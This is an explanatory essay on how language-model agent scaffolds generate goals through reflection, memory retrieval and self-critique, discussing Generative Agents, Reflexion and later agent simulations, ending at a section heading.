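# Reflection and self-set curricula in language-model agents, and where the resulting goals come from

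## How an agent program can produce goals that nobody typed in

A language-model agent is a computer program that repeatedly calls a large language model, carries out the actions specified in the model's text, and includes the results in the next call. Most such agents work on a task that a person has assigned, such as fixing a fault in some software. Since 2023, researchers and companies have also built agents that write part of their own agenda. The program shows the model a record of past activity, prompts it for a plan, a lesson or a next task, and then acts on the response. Nobody typed in that plan or task, but people wrote the prompt that called for it and other people trained the model, so it is unclear how much of the result to credit to any of them or to the agent's past activity.

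### Models, prompts and scaffolds

A large language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets these values, mostly by having the model predict enormous amounts of human text, and afterwards by rewarding some kinds of answers over others. The trained model takes a piece of text, the *prompt*, and returns probabilities for how the text might continue. Software then uses those probabilities to draw a continuation one token (a fragment of about four characters) at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the probability of the continuation $y$ given the prompt $x$ as $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters.

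Ordinary use doesn't change the model's parameters, $\theta$. Each call starts with the same parameters and a fresh prompt, and the model keeps nothing from the previous call. A chatbot can still refer to earlier parts of a conversation because the software around the model silently adds earlier output to each new prompt, as Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*.

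A model accepts only a limited amount of text in one call, and this limit is called the *context window*. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had a context window of 128,000 tokens, while a text of 500,000 words is about 670,000 tokens. An agent that works for days accumulates more text than a window of that size can hold. Larger windows hold more, but Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that models recall details less accurately as the window fills.

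A program called the *scaffold* has to choose what goes into each prompt. (Van Duijn and colleagues call it the harness, and define an agentic language model as the model plus the harness.) The scaffold also reads the answers, runs the tools they call for, and keeps the records. It usually opens every prompt with a block of standing instructions called the *system prompt*.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) breaks one turn of the loop into steps. The scaffold receives an observation $O_t$, which covers only part of the environment. It updates the memory $M_t$ with that observation, the previous plan and the outcome of the previous action. The model then produces a plan $Z_t$ from the memory and the observation, and an action $A_t$ from the plan and the memory. The action changes the environment and starts the next turn. A goal that no person wrote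 can appear in $Z_t$, but it lasts into later turns only if some trace of it is recorded in the memory.

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that plays Pokémon and keeps notes outside its context window. The notes record, for instance, that it has been training on Route 1 for the last 1,234 steps and that Pikachu has gained 8 levels toward a target of 10. When the context resets, the agent reads the notes and continues training. Without them, the next call would contain no sign of the target, and the model would resume training only if something in the game happened to prompt it.

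A stored aim, however, can influence an action only if it is in the prompt when the agent chooses what to do. Many scaffolds retrieve records by their similarity to the current task, and *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a query about investment advice may therefore fail to retrieve the agent's stored safety constraints.

### Four things that go by the name of "goal"

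People in this field use the word "goal" loosely, which causes a good deal of confusion. A restaurant offers an everyday example of each meaning.

A restaurant owner tells the cook to serve good food at a profit. This is a *standing objective*, an overall end that is set in advance and leaves most particulars open. On Tuesday evening the cook notices three crates of ripe tomatoes in the cold room and decides to put tomato soup on Wednesday's menu. Serving the soup is a *generated goal*. Buying basil for it is a *subgoal*, a means to an end already in place, and if the cook drops the soup, that reason for buying basil disappears. The line "we are passionate about local produce" at the foot of the menu is a *descriptive self-statement*. It may be true, and it may even affect what the cook buys, but it doesn't specify anything to do.

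The line between a subgoal and a self-set goal is not sharp. If a restaurant owner asks a cook for good food at a profit, tomato and basil soup is, in a sense, a means to that profit, just as basil is a means to the soup. But the soup recipe almost dictates the basil, whereas thousands of menus could satisfy the owner. Similarly, if an agent's standing objective is to finish the game, bringing Pikachu to level 10 is a subgoal, even though the loop generated it and no person wrote it. Where a goal comes from becomes a more interesting question when the standing objective leaves more options open.

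A model asked to summarize a log of somebody's work at a desk may well write "I am dedicated to research". That sentence decides nothing yet, but if the scaffold stores it and includes it in the next morning's planning prompt, it becomes one of the causes of the plan. Builders write such sentences too. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a study of agents alone on a simulated island, a file describes the agent, named Eko, as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring and learning. The file assigns no activity, but it probably still affects what Eko chooses to do.

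### The loops that write goals

In *reflection over memories*, the scaffold prompts the model to draw general statements from a log of experiences and stores them alongside the log, where later plans can use them. Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation, made this design famous. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) introduced a similar commercial feature called "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, extracts patterns and revises the memories.

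*Self-critique after failure* keeps the assigned task and changes the approach. In Reflexion, also from 2023, the model writes a lesson about a failed attempt, and the scaffold adds it to the prompt for the next attempt.

An agent program with an *automatic curriculum* proposes its own tasks. Voyager, a 2023 agent for the game Minecraft, does this by prompting the model for a next task that suits the agent's current state and past successes and failures.

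Finally, a *loop with no assigned task* lets the agent choose what to do. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran agents with a system prompt that included "You have no external task and can do what you want." Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) presents an open-source scaffold in which the model keeps producing thoughts between messages from people, with no checklist unless the agent makes one.

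Some programs that generate goals don't fit neatly into one of these. *The Shadow Self* (2026) cites Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, open-source projects whose loops generate goals and solve subtasks. Many of those goals are subgoals of an objective the user supplies.

All of these loops make it natural to say that "the agent" reflects, decides and chooses. Van Duijn and colleagues call "self-reflection" a somewhat anthropomorphic term and note that it is debatable whether the model or the harness does the reflecting. We can make progress without settling that debate by asking what the goal depends on.

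### Origin as a question about causes

In one of Szeider's runs, an agent using OpenAI's o3 model was given no task and set itself the objective to "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration". This objective may mostly echo the system prompt, which opens by describing the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and later states that it maintains a database of memories. Or o3 might have settled on some research project whatever the wording, and only borrowed the phrase. The transcript alone can't show which explanation is right, but running the agent again with different wording could.

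In general, a generated goal depends on four inputs. *Builder's text* is everything the designers wrote that reaches the model, including character descriptions, examples and rules. The *model's training* is whatever went into the parameters. *Recorded history* is what the agent has perceived, done and written, as stored and shown to the model again. The *environment* is the world or software in which the agent acts, including any people who talk to it. Write $B$ for the builder's text, $H$ for the history and $E$ for what the environment shows at the moment. The scaffold assembles a prompt $x = s(B, H, E)$, and the model with parameters $\theta$ supplies the goal:

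$$g \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x).$$

One can find out what an input contributes by changing it, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the goal changes. The symbol $\sim$ means that the software draws the goal at random from a distribution, so the same inputs can yield different goals. A single run before and after the change therefore proves very little, and it takes many runs to compare how often each goal comes up.

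In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) identified much the same four inputs by observing an agent that proposes its own tasks. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and could read, write and list files. It explored the files around it only when the system prompt encouraged it to. When it failed to record that it had finished a task, it often proposed the same task again in the next run. Without supervision, it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a palindrome checker and several programs that check for square numbers. The researchers attributed these choices to how common such exercises are in training data. User feedback changed the next run's tasks but was then lost because the agent did not store it.

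These observations are qualitative, and some are better supported than others. The effect of the prompt came close to being properly tested, since the researchers saw the agent with and without the encouragement. The explanation from training data is a very plausible inference from what the tasks look like, but the researchers did not check it by putting a differently trained model into the same scaffold.

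### An invented example

Here is how the test would go in a case simple enough to follow throughout. Everything in it, including the numbers, is invented.

A public library runs a small agent for its front desk. Every evening the scaffold sends the model an instruction ("You assist the front desk. Read the log and write one aim for tomorrow"), the week's log of visitors' questions, and a status line showing which machines work. Many of the questions are about printing from a phone. A technician runs the model twenty times on one evening's input, and in seventeen runs it writes, "Make a one-page guide to printing from a phone." The technician then makes the following changes one at a time, restoring the original set-up before each.

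| Input changed | What the technician does | Most common aim in twenty runs |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's text | Replaces "assist the front desk" with "cut the front desk's costs" | Introduce a charge for printing |
| Recorded history | Removes the questions about printing from the log | Update the list of opening hours |
| Model's training | Swaps in a model from another company | Put up a sign by the printer explaining phone printing |
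| Environment | Unplugs the printer, so that the status line shows a fault | Get the printer repaired |

Different features of the guide came from different sources. Its subject, printing, came from the log, given that the printer was working. The aim of helping visitors rather than charging them came from the instruction, and the choice of a guide over a sign came from the model. We can't assign each source a percentage of the guide, because changing the log, the printer's condition, the instruction or the model was enough on its own to eliminate the guide.

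When an agent runs for a long time, its recorded history depends partly on its other inputs, because its earlier goals help to produce that history. Suppose the guide goes up on Tuesday and visitors spend the rest of the week asking about a mistake in it. On Friday, the agent will aim to correct the guide. If the technician swaps in the cost-cutting instruction only on Friday and leaves the log unchanged, the new goal may still concern the guide. If the cost-cutting instruction had been there from Monday, there would be no guide and no questions about it. Both experiments are legitimate. The Friday swap measures the instruction's effect at the moment of choosing, while the Monday swap also includes its earlier effects through the log. A claim that "the goal came from the agent's experience" can therefore be right about Friday's choice but rather misleading about the whole week, since the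 original instruction helped to shape that experience.

### How clean the real comparisons are

Real experiments seldom change just one thing. Szeider ran six models three times each in the same scaffold with the same system prompt, which is about the right design for isolating the model's effect. But the models had different limits on output length and different settings for temperature, which controls how random the output is. A human operator also answered when the agents wrote to him, and the average number of messages per run ranged from 0.7 for o3 to 8.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. Some models therefore received far more outside input than others, although this was because they asked for it.

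*Is this machine playing?* reports on a main group of thirteen agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.7 inside the Claude Code program, five on GPT-5.5 inside Codex, and five on Kimi K2.6 inside Kimi Code. All thirteen agents in the main group began with the same island and the same initial files, which is a useful control. Between the three groups, however, both the model and the surrounding coding program changed, so a difference in behaviour could come from either. The study also includes five Claude Code agents that had a shorter system prompt and lacked the file describing Eko as curious. This comparison tests the effect of the builder's text, but it cannot separate the effect of the file from that of the other wording. The researchers also deleted parts of the agents' memory logs, which hurt performance on later tasks, according to Digital Trends' *What does an AI agent do when it’s left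 alone*. This result suggests that the history is useful to the agent, but it does not show whether different memories would have led to different goals on the island.

Running every comparison perfectly would show what each generated goal depends on, but not whether any of those goals is the agent's own. Nachkov and colleagues lean towards a deflationary view, on which the implementation or the system prompt always constrains the agent's goals and the agent only *appears* to choose them. Yet if a woman sails because her parents sailed and her town has a harbour, her goal has traceable causes, and hardly anyone would conclude that it is not hers. Whether an agent's case resembles hers depends on what it takes to own a goal, and philosophers have several competing accounts of that.

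## How reflection over memories leads to plans

Tracing an agent's goals to their causes requires knowing what its builders put into the prompts. *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) includes many of its prompts, which makes its system a good one to study. Park and colleagues built Smallville, a small video-game town with 25 residents, and ran each resident as an agent on gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT available to them at the time. The residents have no assigned task. They get up, go to work, chat and go to bed, and the researchers wanted this behavior to look believable to an observer. (These verbs are shorthand, and Park and colleagues note that they do not imply genuine agency.) The main run covered only two days of game time and cost thousands of dollars.

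### A character in one paragraph

The researchers wrote one paragraph about each resident. John Lin, for example, runs the pharmacy, loves to help people and is always looking for ways to make it easier for customers to get their medication. He has a wife and a son, thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind, and likes to discuss local politics with a colleague. The scaffold splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each piece as one of John's first memories.

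So John starts the simulation with something close to a standing objective, which is to make medication easier to get. If he later planned to rearrange the pharmacy counter to shorten the wait, the plan would be new, but its purpose would come from a phrase the researchers wrote. This would be easy to miss, because his initial memories are stored as part of his history, in the same list as everything he later sees and does.

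The researchers also drew the town by hand and started each agent with knowledge of its home, its workplace and the usual shops. As an agent walks around, the game server sends it a description of what is within a set distance.

### How a memory gets into a prompt

All of this goes into the *memory stream*, a list of plain English sentences. The scaffold records when each sentence was stored and when it was last retrieved. Many of the sentences are observations, such as "The refrigerator is empty," but the list also includes the agent's plans and reflections.

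The list of memories soon outgrows the model's context window, and Park and colleagues found that summarizing it doesn't work well. They asked Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, what she was passionate about. She gave a bland answer about collaborating on projects and keeping the café clean when she worked from a summary of all her memories. When she was given selected memories instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events such as her Valentine's Day party.

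To select memories, the scaffold compares each one with a *query*, a text that describes the present situation or asks something about it. Every memory gets three numbers. *Recency* is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the scaffold last retrieved the memory. *Importance* is a whole number from 1 to 10. The model supplies it in answer to a prompt that puts brushing one's teeth at 1 and a break-up at 10. (It gave 2 to cleaning up a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date.)

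*Relevance* is closeness in meaning to the query. The scaffold uses a language model to turn each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. If the memory has the vector $u$ and the query has the vector $v$, relevance is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

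Since the three numbers have different ranges, the scaffold rescales each of them so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A raw value $x$ turns into

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

and the score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{rec}}\,\widehat{\text{recency}} + \alpha_{\text{imp}}\,\widehat{\text{importance}} + \alpha_{\text{rel}}\,\widehat{\text{relevance}}$$

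The researchers set all three weights to 1. The memories with the highest scores go into the prompt, as many as fit.

Ruth is an invented resident who keeps a garden. It is morning, the query is "Ruth is deciding what to do in the garden today", and her memory stream holds three memories. The table shows each raw value, followed by an arrow and the rescaled value.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
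|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth is eating toast | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.72 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Omar asked Ruth to enter the flower show | 24 | 0.887 → 0.48 | 6 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 1.00 | 2.11 |
| Ruth's sister is moving abroad | 48 | 0.786 → 0.00 | 9 → 1.00 | 0.75 → 0.25 | 1.25 |

If the prompt has room for only one memory, Omar's request goes in, and Ruth will probably spend the morning on her dahlias. That outcome depends on the weights somebody chose, although nobody chose the outcome itself. If importance had a weight of 4, the sister's move would score highest, at 4.25 against 3.98 for the flower show, and Ruth might write a letter instead.

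The rescaling matters more than it seems to, because a factor of 0.995 per hour is a very slow decay. A memory takes about 138 game hours, nearly six days, to lose half of its raw recency, and the whole simulation lasted two days. Rescaling stretches the small gap between 0.995 and 0.786 to the full range from 1 to 0. In Ruth's case, the difference in recency between this morning and the day before yesterday therefore counts as much as the difference in importance between toast and a sister's emigration.

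Retrieving a memory also resets its recency to the maximum. Once the memory of the flower show has gone into a prompt, it starts the next day with a higher recency score than memories the scaffold didn't retrieve, so an aim that appears in one plan is a bit more likely to appear in the next. The model rates a memory's importance only once, when the scaffold stores it, so a remark that seems trivial on Monday keeps its low rating even if it has become very important by Friday.

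### From records to reflections

An agent that has only a log of observations, however well it searches them, can mistake frequent contact for a close relationship. Park and colleagues asked Klaus Mueller, a simulated student, which of the people he knew he would choose to spend an hour with. With only observations to go on, Klaus chose Wolfgang, his dorm neighbour, because Wolfgang's name came up most often, although the two only ever passed each other in the corridor. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria Lopez, who shares his enthusiasm for research but works in a different field.

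An agent reflects when the importance ratings of its latest events add up to more than 150. Nineteen events rated 8 are enough, as are 76 events rated 2, so an agent reflects sooner on a dramatic day than on a day of housework. In practice, agents reflected two or three times a day. The timing depends both on what happens in the town and on how poignant the model rates it.

The scaffold then shows the model the agent's 100 most recent records and prompts it for the three most salient high-level questions that could be answered from them. For Klaus, the questions included what topic he is passionate about and what his relationship with Maria is. Each question becomes a query for the retrieval function, which can bring up memories from well before the last 100, including earlier reflections. The scaffold gives the model the retrieved memories as a numbered list, with the prompt "What 5 high-level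 insights can you infer from the above statements?" and an instruction to cite the statements behind each insight. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, with statements 1, 2, 8 and 15 cited as evidence. The scaffold stores the insight in the memory stream, with pointers to the cited memories.

Later reflections can cite earlier ones as evidence, so reflections form a tree. The bottom of Klaus's tree consists of observations, such as that he is writing a research paper. The statement that he enjoys reading a book on gentrification is an earlier reflection, because enjoyment can't be observed on the game map and has to be inferred. Higher up, the model has combined such statements into a description of Klaus as highly dedicated to his research. A reader can follow the pointers from that description back to what he did. However, the pointers only record which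 statements the model cited, and these may differ from the ones that influenced its output. To find out whether statement 8 made any difference, one would have to delete it and run the prompt again.

These prompts include no question about what Klaus should do. In *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents*, Feng, Feng and Qin (2023) treat the whole procedure as summarizing. They describe the three questions as an extremely short summary of the last 100 records, and the insights as a summary with references. That fits the examples well, since "Klaus is dedicated to his research" is the agent's description of itself.

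The description is not neutral, however, because the prompt asks for "high-level" insights, which invites statements about character. The library visits came from the log, but the model generated the question of what Klaus is *passionate* about. In the interviews, Klaus is passionate about social justice, and Abigail Chen, an animator, is passionate about creative projects. The shared word probably reflects how this particular model writes about people, though both agents' starting paragraphs could happen to contain it.

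Builders can also design reflections to guide future behaviour. In *CityReal* (2026), a simulation of city life, the scaffold prompts the model to reflect at the end of each simulated day. The model gets a summary of the day, up to 24 memories from it and the eight most relevant earlier reflections, and returns up to four new reflections on a fixed form. The form has fields for a context, a tendency in the agent's behaviour, the evidence for it and its implication for future behaviour. By including that last field, the builders ensure that every reflection contains a bit of a plan. The storage rules also favour habits. A reflection that agrees with an existing one is merged into it, and one with little evidence gets no entry of its own, so a passion that develops in a single afternoon might not be stored.

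### From reflections to a day's plan

In Smallville, a reflection such as "Klaus is dedicated to his research" can affect what Klaus does in two ways. First, when the scaffold retrieves memories relevant to the present situation, it ranks reflections together with observations and plans by the same score. Second, the reflection can contribute to a short *agent summary*, which the scaffold puts at the top of many prompts. To write the summary, the scaffold runs three fixed queries about the agent's core characteristics, current daily occupation and feeling about its recent progress in life. The model summarizes the retrieved memories, and the scaffold adds the agent's name, age and innate traits. The scaffold renews the summary at intervals.

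The system's builders wrote those three queries, which determine which parts of a long history are regularly retrieved. A reflection on Klaus's dedication closely matches the query about core characteristics. A reflection that he owes Wolfgang a favour matches none of the three, so ordinary retrieval would have to bring it up at the right moment.

The prompt for a day's plan consists of the agent summary, a list of what the agent did the day before, today's date, and an unfinished line for the model to continue. For Eddy Lin, the pharmacist's son, that line is "Here is Eddy's plan today in broad strokes: 1)". The model wrote a plan in which he gets up at 8, has classes from 10, works on his new composition from 1 to 5, has dinner at 5:30, and finishes his schoolwork and goes to bed by 11. Plans like this have five to eight parts.

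Some parts of the plan can be roughly traced to their sources. Eddy's summary describes him as a music theory student who is working on a composition for a class, is excited about it, and wants to spend more hours on it in the coming days. The four hours in the afternoon look like a direct result. His intention to spend more time most likely entered the summary through the query about his recent progress, since an answer about how someone is getting on may well include what they want to do next. The prompt doesn't show whether the composition came from Eddy's starting paragraph or the model made it up on an earlier day.

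The plan's first item, getting up and completing the morning routine, repeats the first item in the list of yesterday's activities almost word for word, so the plan took its form and some of its content from the recorded history. Dinner at 5:30 has no source in the printed part of the prompt. The simplest explanation is that it comes from the model's training text, in which students have dinner.

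The scaffold stores the plan in the memory stream and has the model split it into subgoals, first by the hour and then in steps of 5 to 15 minutes. For example, the composition session includes an hour of brainstorming at 1:00 and a break at 4:00, and the break includes a snack at 4:00, a short walk at 4:05 and some tidying at 4:50. The scaffold works out the details only for the near future, since later parts of the plan may change. Without a plan, the model tends to choose whatever suits the time of day. Park and colleagues explain that Klaus would then eat lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00.

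At every time step, the scaffold stores what the agent perceives and asks the model whether the agent should continue with its current plan or react. For example, John comes home early and sees Eddy taking a walk. The scaffold retrieves the facts that Eddy is working on a composition and likes to walk when he thinks about music, and the model suggests that John could ask him about the composition. The scaffold then rewrites John's plan from that moment on.

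The environment can influence an agent's plans at this step, and the researchers showed this with something close to a test of changing one input. While Isabella was cooking, a user could change the status of her stove to "burning", and she would turn it off and make breakfast again. When a user set her shower to "leaking water", she fetched tools from the living room and tried to fix it. These are demonstrations rather than repeated trials, but it is implausible that Isabella would have fetched the tools without the leak.

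Some agents changed their aims without a user's involvement. Many at first went to the café for lunch. Some of them later learned of a nearby bar that had been on the map all along. As they added it to their record of the map, they began to have lunch there, although the researchers had meant the bar for later in the day.

### What the interview test measured

Park and colleagues tested the parts of the system by interviewing agents at the end of the two days. They asked 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. Each of 100 raters watched a replay of one agent's life, with access to its memory stream, and then ranked five answers to one question from each group by how believable they were. Four of the five answers to each question came from versions of the agent with more or less of its memory available. The fifth came from a crowdworker who had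 watched the same replay and answered in character. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for rating game players.

| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No access to reflections | 26.88 |
| No access to reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| No access to observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one between the bottom two. The gap between two ratings corresponds to the probability that raters would prefer one answer to the other. If the researchers kept TrueSkill's standard settings, as an average rating of about 25 suggests, raters would prefer the full system's answer to the one without reflections about 69% of the time, and to the one without any memory about 93% of the time. The researchers describe the second gap as eight standard deviations.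 They divided by the uncertainty of the ratings, which shrinks as more people take part, so the figure doesn't measure how different the answers seemed to the raters.

Without reflections, Maria answered that she didn't know what to give Wolfgang for his birthday, even though she had talked with him many times. With them, she suggested books or software for composing music with mathematics, which is his subject. Her suggestion is at least the beginning of a plan, and it depended on a general statement that no single observation contained.

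However, all the versions answered from memories of the same two days, which the researchers had simulated with the full system. They cut off parts of the memory only for the interviews, because separate runs would have diverged and been hard to compare. They expect the true differences to be larger, since a town without reflection would have gone worse from the start. This is plausible, but the method could also exaggerate the differences. If Maria spent an afternoon at the library because of a reflection, then without access to it she has to explain the afternoon without knowing the reason, a difficulty she wouldn't have if she had never reflected.

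The design is a more serious limit on what we can learn about where goals come from. No version without reflection made a plan and carried it out, so we can't tell whether different goals would have arisen. The raters also judged believability, and many different goals are believable. A plan to study after lunch suits almost any student, whether it comes from a tree of reflections or from the model's general idea of students.

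The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) misreports the experiment. It says that removing reflection made the agents' behaviour degenerate into repetition within 48 simulated hours. That result would supply the missing evidence, but Park and colleagues did not simulate the agents without reflection. Their 48-hour simulation used the full system, and their example of repetition, in which Klaus eats lunch three times, describes a model without plans.

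### Where three of the town's aims came from

Isabella's Valentine's Day party is the easiest goal to trace, because the researchers gave her the intention at the start, along with the place, date and hours (5 to 7 p.m.). She invited friends and customers, spent the afternoon before the party decorating the café, and asked Maria to help. Maria, whose starting description included a crush on Klaus, invited him to join her. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents, including Isabella, knew about the party, and 5 of the 12 she had invited came.

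The researchers credit the agent architecture with the inviting, the decorating and the date, none of which was scripted. But Isabella's inviting and decorating were subgoals of an aim that came with her character. Only Isabella knew about the party at the start, so Klaus picked up the goal of going to it during the simulation. For every agent that claimed to know about the party, the researchers found the conversation in its memory stream where it had heard the news.

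Some agents heard about the party without forming a goal to attend. Of the seven who stayed away, three had other commitments; Rajiv, a painter, had a show coming up. The other four expressed interest but had made no plan to go. The invitation may have been missing from the prompt when the model wrote their plans for the day. A similar failure did occur with Tom Moreno. He told the interviewer that he would discuss the election with Isabella at the party "if one is happening", because the scaffold had retrieved his intention to talk to her there but not the memory that there was a party.

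The researchers also set up the election, by putting Sam Moore's candidacy for mayor into his first memories. In two days, the number of agents who knew of it rose from one to eight. When Tom asks why he is running, Sam replies that he has been involved in local politics for years and feels he can make a difference. Sam had the goal from the start, although his answer makes it sound like one he developed through experience.

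A user can address an agent as its "inner voice", which makes the model more likely to treat the words as a directive. When a user told the agent John Lin in this voice that he was going to run against Sam in the election, John decided to run and told his wife and son. Yet in his starting paragraph John thinks well of Sam, and in another exchange he says that he and his friends have agreed to vote for Sam. An agent's stated reasons are therefore poor evidence of where its goal came from.

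Isabella also developed an interest in literature that nobody had assigned her. While she was preparing the party, other agents suggested additions such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. These didn't suit her character, but she rarely said no. Later, when an interviewer asked whether she liked English literature, she answered, "Yes, I'm very interested in literature!" Park and colleagues conclude that the interests of others had shaped her own. They suspect that *instruction tuning*, the later stage of training in which a model learns to follow requests helpfully, made all the agents too cooperative.

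The evidence that experience gave Isabella a goal is thin. An over-agreeable model may say yes to "Do you like literature?" whatever has happened to it, so the researchers would have needed to ask Isabella before the party as well, or to ask a second Isabella who never heard the suggestions. They did make a before-and-after comparison elsewhere, asking every agent at the start and again at the end which other agents it knew. An interest in literature is also not yet a goal, and they report no literary event that Isabella went on to plan.

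Still, Klaus may be another case. He studies sociology and researches gentrification, but in his interview he says he is inspired by the intersection of local politics, medication development and mathematical patterns in nature. Those subjects fit the mayoral campaign, John's pharmacy and Wolfgang's music better than they fit Klaus. If he did pick up other residents' interests, they reached him through his recorded history, but many of them probably began as phrases in those residents' starting paragraphs. The Shakespeare reading may likewise go back to Ayesha Khan, a student writing a thesis on the language of Shakespeare's plays, though the published account doesn't name who suggested it. In this way, an idea that Isabella gained through experience can have started as text the builders wrote for her neighbour.

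Later work gives some support to the explanation from training. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents play a donation game, in which a donor can give up a payoff of $c$ so that a randomly chosen partner gains a larger benefit $b$. The two never meet again, and each agent is told to maximize its own long-term payoff. Unless other agents learn who gave and who didn't, giving only lowers the donor's payoff. GPT-4o mini, a chat model from the same company as gpt-3.5-turbo, still gave 36% of the time, but the chat version of DeepSeek-V3.1 and LLaMA 4 Maverick never gave. So some chat models cooperate excessively and others don't, and running Isabella on a different model might have been enough to preserve her indifference to Shakespeare.

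### Whether later simulations bear the result out

Testing the 2023 result would require rerunning the town simulation with reflection disabled from the start. Simulations from 2025 and 2026 remove or vary related features instead, so they neither confirm nor overturn the result.

In the donation game of Zhu and colleagues, the agents also reflect, but the system prompt fixes their objective throughout. In the full system, the recipient of a donation or a refusal posts public gossip about the donor, so giving can benefit the donor through reputation. In a reflection step, each agent reviews everything it knows and considers how to serve its objective better, and the scaffold stores the result in the agent's memory. Because the objective is fixed, reflection can change only the agent's strategy, such as whether to give in order to protect its reputation. We therefore can't learn from this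 game whether reflection leads to new aims.

*What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) reports that agents for computer-aided engineering solved 106 of 110 tasks both with and without an added instruction to reflect, and suggests that current models check their own work unprompted. A strong 2026 model might similarly infer from the raw log that Klaus cares about research, whereas gpt-3.5-turbo needed a separate call. However, a reflection in Smallville also keeps that conclusion in the memory stream for the following days. A better model can draw the conclusion within a single call, but something must still be stored for later use.

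*CitySim* (2025), another simulation of city life, has a module that builds an agent's beliefs about places from experience, a process fairly similar to reflection. Removing it markedly lowered the scores for human-likeness, a change in the same direction as the 2023 result. But removing the module for the agent's needs caused the largest drop in the scores for activities and for reactions to events. In *POSIM* (2026), a simulation of public opinion on social media, the content of the agents' posts suffered most when the researchers removed the module for desires. Both systems give their agents an explicit source of wants, whereas Smallville mostly relies on wants appearing in the starting paragraphs and the summaries. As in 2023, though, the scores measure how lifelike the behaviour is, not which goals arose.

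The amount of the past an agent can see also affects its behavior, but the effect depends on what else is in the prompt. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) varied the length of memory in a society of agents running on Google's Gemini. When the agents had personalities written by the builder, long memories made cooperation collapse, because the model interpreted the accumulated past more and more negatively. Without those personalities, the agents followed Gemini's own cooperative disposition, and the population remained broadly cooperative.

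In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of goals directly. They simulated ten people for 60 days with gpt-5.6-luna, then ran two more weeks in several versions. In one version, the characters could no longer adopt new goals that take more than one session, such as submitting a paper. In the second week, they had no active project 30% of the time, against 1% in the full system. Chains of connected actions shrank from an average of 8.7 actions to 2.0. One character, Mei, went from organizing cover for breaks to taking one break after another. Gong and colleagues ran each version only once. It is unsurprising that projects ran out when nobody could start new ones, but the old goals kept the characters busy for about a week first, so a two-day simulation like Smallville could easily miss the effect.

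Meanwhile, the score for how well behaviour followed from a character's past rose from 53.6 to 58.5. A character who takes up nothing new has fewer chances to act out of character. Such a character could also have fewer chances to seem unbelievable, which is a good reason not to treat the 2023 believability ratings as a measure of how well an agent forms goals.

Gong and colleagues also found that models don't reliably use past information to form good new goals, even with the full history in the prompt. When the model wrote every character's days directly, without their scaffold, between 60.5% and 73.5% of the actions were near-duplicates of others, compared with 22.3% with the scaffold. Much of the improvement may come from mechanisms the builders added. The scaffold introduces random outside events, such as a new preprint or a concert. It also has the model write several possible outcomes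 for an action, from good to bad, and then picks one at random, because the model favoured success when it chose for itself. Without this random choice, exact repetition rose from 2% to 8%. So when a character sets a sensible new goal in response to a failed experiment in its recorded history, the experiment may have failed because of a random draw.

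## How self-critique makes new plans for an assigned task

The residents of Smallville had no assigned task, which made it hard to tell whether reflection gave them new aims. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) designed *Reflexion* to let an agent learn from failure through written lessons, without changing the model's parameters. People fix the agent's task in advance, so we can see what reflection changes when the goal stays the same.

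### From an attempt to a lesson

Reflexion has three components. The *Actor* is a language model that writes thoughts and actions. The full record of one attempt is called a *trajectory*. The *Evaluator* scores the trajectory, often only as a success or failure. Depending on the task, the Evaluator is a hand-written rule, a comparison with the correct answer, a set of software tests or another model call. The *Self-Reflection model* uses the trajectory, the score and any earlier lessons to write a new lesson.

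If $\tau_t$ is the trajectory of attempt $t$ and $m_t$ is the memory of lessons so far, the score $r_t$ and the new lesson $\ell_t$ are

$$r_t = M_e(\tau_t), \qquad \ell_t = M_{sr}(\tau_t, r_t, m_t),$$

where $M_e$ is the Evaluator and $M_{sr}$ the Self-Reflection model. The scaffold adds $\ell_t$ to the memory, and the Actor tries again with the task and the updated memory in its prompt. This continues until the Evaluator accepts a trajectory or the attempts run out. The memory holds up to three lessons for household tasks and questions, and one for programming. Once it is full, each new lesson pushes out the oldest. The scaffold needs no retrieval score like the one in Smallville, because so few lessons always fit in the prompt.

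Diagnosing the failure is the hard part. If an attempt fails after thirty actions, the model can't tell from the score alone which action was the mistake. Conventional reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make rewarded behaviour more likely, works this out gradually over many attempts. Reflexion instead has the model read the trajectory once and guess which action was wrong.

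### A mug, a lamp and two attempts

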